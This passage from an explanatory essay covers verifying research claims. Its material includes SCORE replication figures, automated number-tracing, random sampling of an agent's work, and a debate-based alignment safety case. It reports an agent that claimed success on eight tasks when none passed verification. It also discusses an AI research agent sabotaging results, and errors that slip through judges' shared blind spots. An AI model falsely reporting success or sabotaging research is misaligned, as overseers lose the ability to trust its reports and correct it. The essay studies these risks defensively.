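*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a later and larger test from SCORE, reports replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers. Weighted by paper, 49.3% gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. The samples were large enough that the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, or from explaining about 6% of the variation in the outcome to about 1%. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers repeat only positive results, because some of those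 results were positive partly by luck.

People predicted the outcomes of SCORE's replications with 76% accuracy when they discussed the claims in structured groups, and 78% when they traded in markets. In the pooled analysis by Gordon and colleagues, market prices and average survey answers were also about equally well correlated with the outcomes. Discussion and markets each get roughly one finding in four wrong. That is accurate enough to choose which findings to repeat first, but a weak basis for relying on any single finding.

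Three automated methods, including a market populated by bots, did not consistently predict which claims would replicate. SCORE began in 2019, so today's models may well do better. Developers would need new replications to test this, since a model may have been trained on reports of the old ones.

Debaters can still disagree about whether a completed replication succeeded. The SCORE researchers applied 13 definitions of success, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the new data with the original data, which already supported the claim. Debaters should therefore agree on a definition before anybody collects the new data.

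### What a re-run can replace

AI agents are making re-runs cheaper, but a re-run still depends heavily on what the original researchers shared. They had made data available for only 24% of the 600 papers that SCORE assessed. SCORE tested 143 papers, and for some of them the team had to rebuild the data from public sources.

| What the team had | Reproduced approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
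| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Any (all 143 papers) | 74% | 54% |
| Data rebuilt from public sources | 38% | 11% |

Ding and colleagues describe an attempt to repeat 18 published studies of language models. None of the studies that could be run reproduced fully. They also warn that releasing code and data is not enough to reveal problems such as test data leaking into training.

SCORE's researchers found that the different measures of repeatability were only weakly related to one another, so a judge shouldn't treat a successful re-run as a substitute for a replication with new patients.

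When the subject of an experiment is itself a computer program, a replication takes little more effort than a re-run. A claim that one training method beats another is a claim about frequencies, and an agent can collect new data by training again with different random numbers. A judge can therefore ask for a real replication of such claims whenever there is enough computing time. Agents help much less with replicating drug trials, because they can read 400 files in minutes but can't shorten a year of follow-up.

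### A working order for checks

A judge with limited resources can start with the cheap checks and let the debate decide where the expensive ones go.

1. Authenticate the record.
2. Re-run a random sample of the work.
3. Collect new data where the verdict turns on one result.

Authentication comes first because every later argument relies on the record. In the trial, the clinics could sign their files when they create them, or confirm a sample afterwards. For computer experiments, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that searches the agent's result files for each number in a paper and scores how well the surrounding text matches the source. It also scores nearby numbers as decoys, to judge whether the match is better than a coincidence. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified.

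The program certified only 23% of the numbers it checked, but people could trace most of the rest, 57% in one sample and 72% in another. An uncertified number should therefore go to a human reader rather than count as a lie. An AI model given the same evidence recognised more of the genuine numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. A system can also require an agent to pass a check before it continues. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed when the system required verification.

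The random sample should be drawn after the agent has submitted its report, so that the agent can't take special care with the chosen parts. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what such checks can guarantee when the checker sometimes makes mistakes. If a claim depends on J requirements and at least one is false, checking one at random has at least a 1/J chance of exposing the claim. More checks catch more false claims, but each also gives a true claim another chance to fail. The paper therefore sets separate limits on accepting false claims and on rejecting true ones.

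In the trial, if a tenth of the agent's files differ from the clinics' originals, comparing 29 random files will find a discrepancy 95% of the time. But if the person comparing them wrongly flags 1% of matching files, an honest agent will fail at least one of the 29 checks about a quarter of the time. Having a second, independent reader check each apparent discrepancy would reduce that chance to about 0.3% and add little work, because few files need a second look. The number of reports to sample depends on the stake and on how often a re-run exposes a lie.

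New data come last because they cost the most, and by then the debate should have reduced how much is needed. If the dispute has narrowed to the twelve dropouts, a nurse can telephone them in an afternoon. If ten of them confirm a relapse, the drug group has 30 relapses, which settles the count without a new trial. A full replication is worth considering when the debaters agree on the record but the verdict still depends on whether this one trial's result was due to chance. If several independent trials support the drug and any one could be wrong without changing the conclusion, repeating one of them adds little.

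### When a wrong verdict is acceptable

Even after these checks, some verdicts will be wrong. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can state how many wrong verdicts the use can tolerate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive a paper and reset the data centre. The danger they consider in detail is that the agent sabotages research by producing false results. Their argument needs four claims:

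1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction below a limit ε.
4. The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with an error rate of ε.

The last claim depends on Z, the number of bad actions that sabotage would require. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, ε is 1%, and errors occur independently. The agent then makes ten errors per run on average.

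| Bad actions needed for sabotage (Z) | Share of runs with at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly all |
| 10 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.3% |

An error rate that is harmless if sabotage takes 30 steps is disastrous if it takes one. Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the judges' mistakes lie, so they cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as it could be.

An average error rate also allows errors to cluster in a few runs. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth has an error rate of 1% too. Continued training is meant to prevent this, since debates evaluate every action and developers update the agent at short intervals. It can work only for actions that judges recognise as bad. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training but worry about systematic ones. They propose comparing human judgement with known answers in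 areas such as mathematics, but note that the results may not carry over to questions without known answers.

The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates it n times. The developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition helps against a judge's occasional mistakes, but an error in a blind spot that all the judges share will get through all n debates. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

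The argument fails when a single action can cause unacceptable harm (Z = 1), because there is no chance to retrain the agent after a mistake. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating several candidate actions and debating them before the agent takes any. They think this could help keep the error rate down but would only partly solve the problem of a single disastrous error.

The same distinction applies to the drug. If a hospital prescribes it to some patients and records their relapses each month, a wrong verdict does limited harm before the hospital can correct it. If the hospital group uses the verdict to close the only factory that makes the older drug, it may not be able to undo the mistake. Suppose the debate's verdict is wrong 12% of the time and a second trial would cut that to 2%. The trial is then worth running if the harm from a wrong decision would be more than ten times the trial's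 combined expense and delay. A wrong decision about the monthly prescriptions probably wouldn't do that much harm, but a wrong decision to close the factory easily could.
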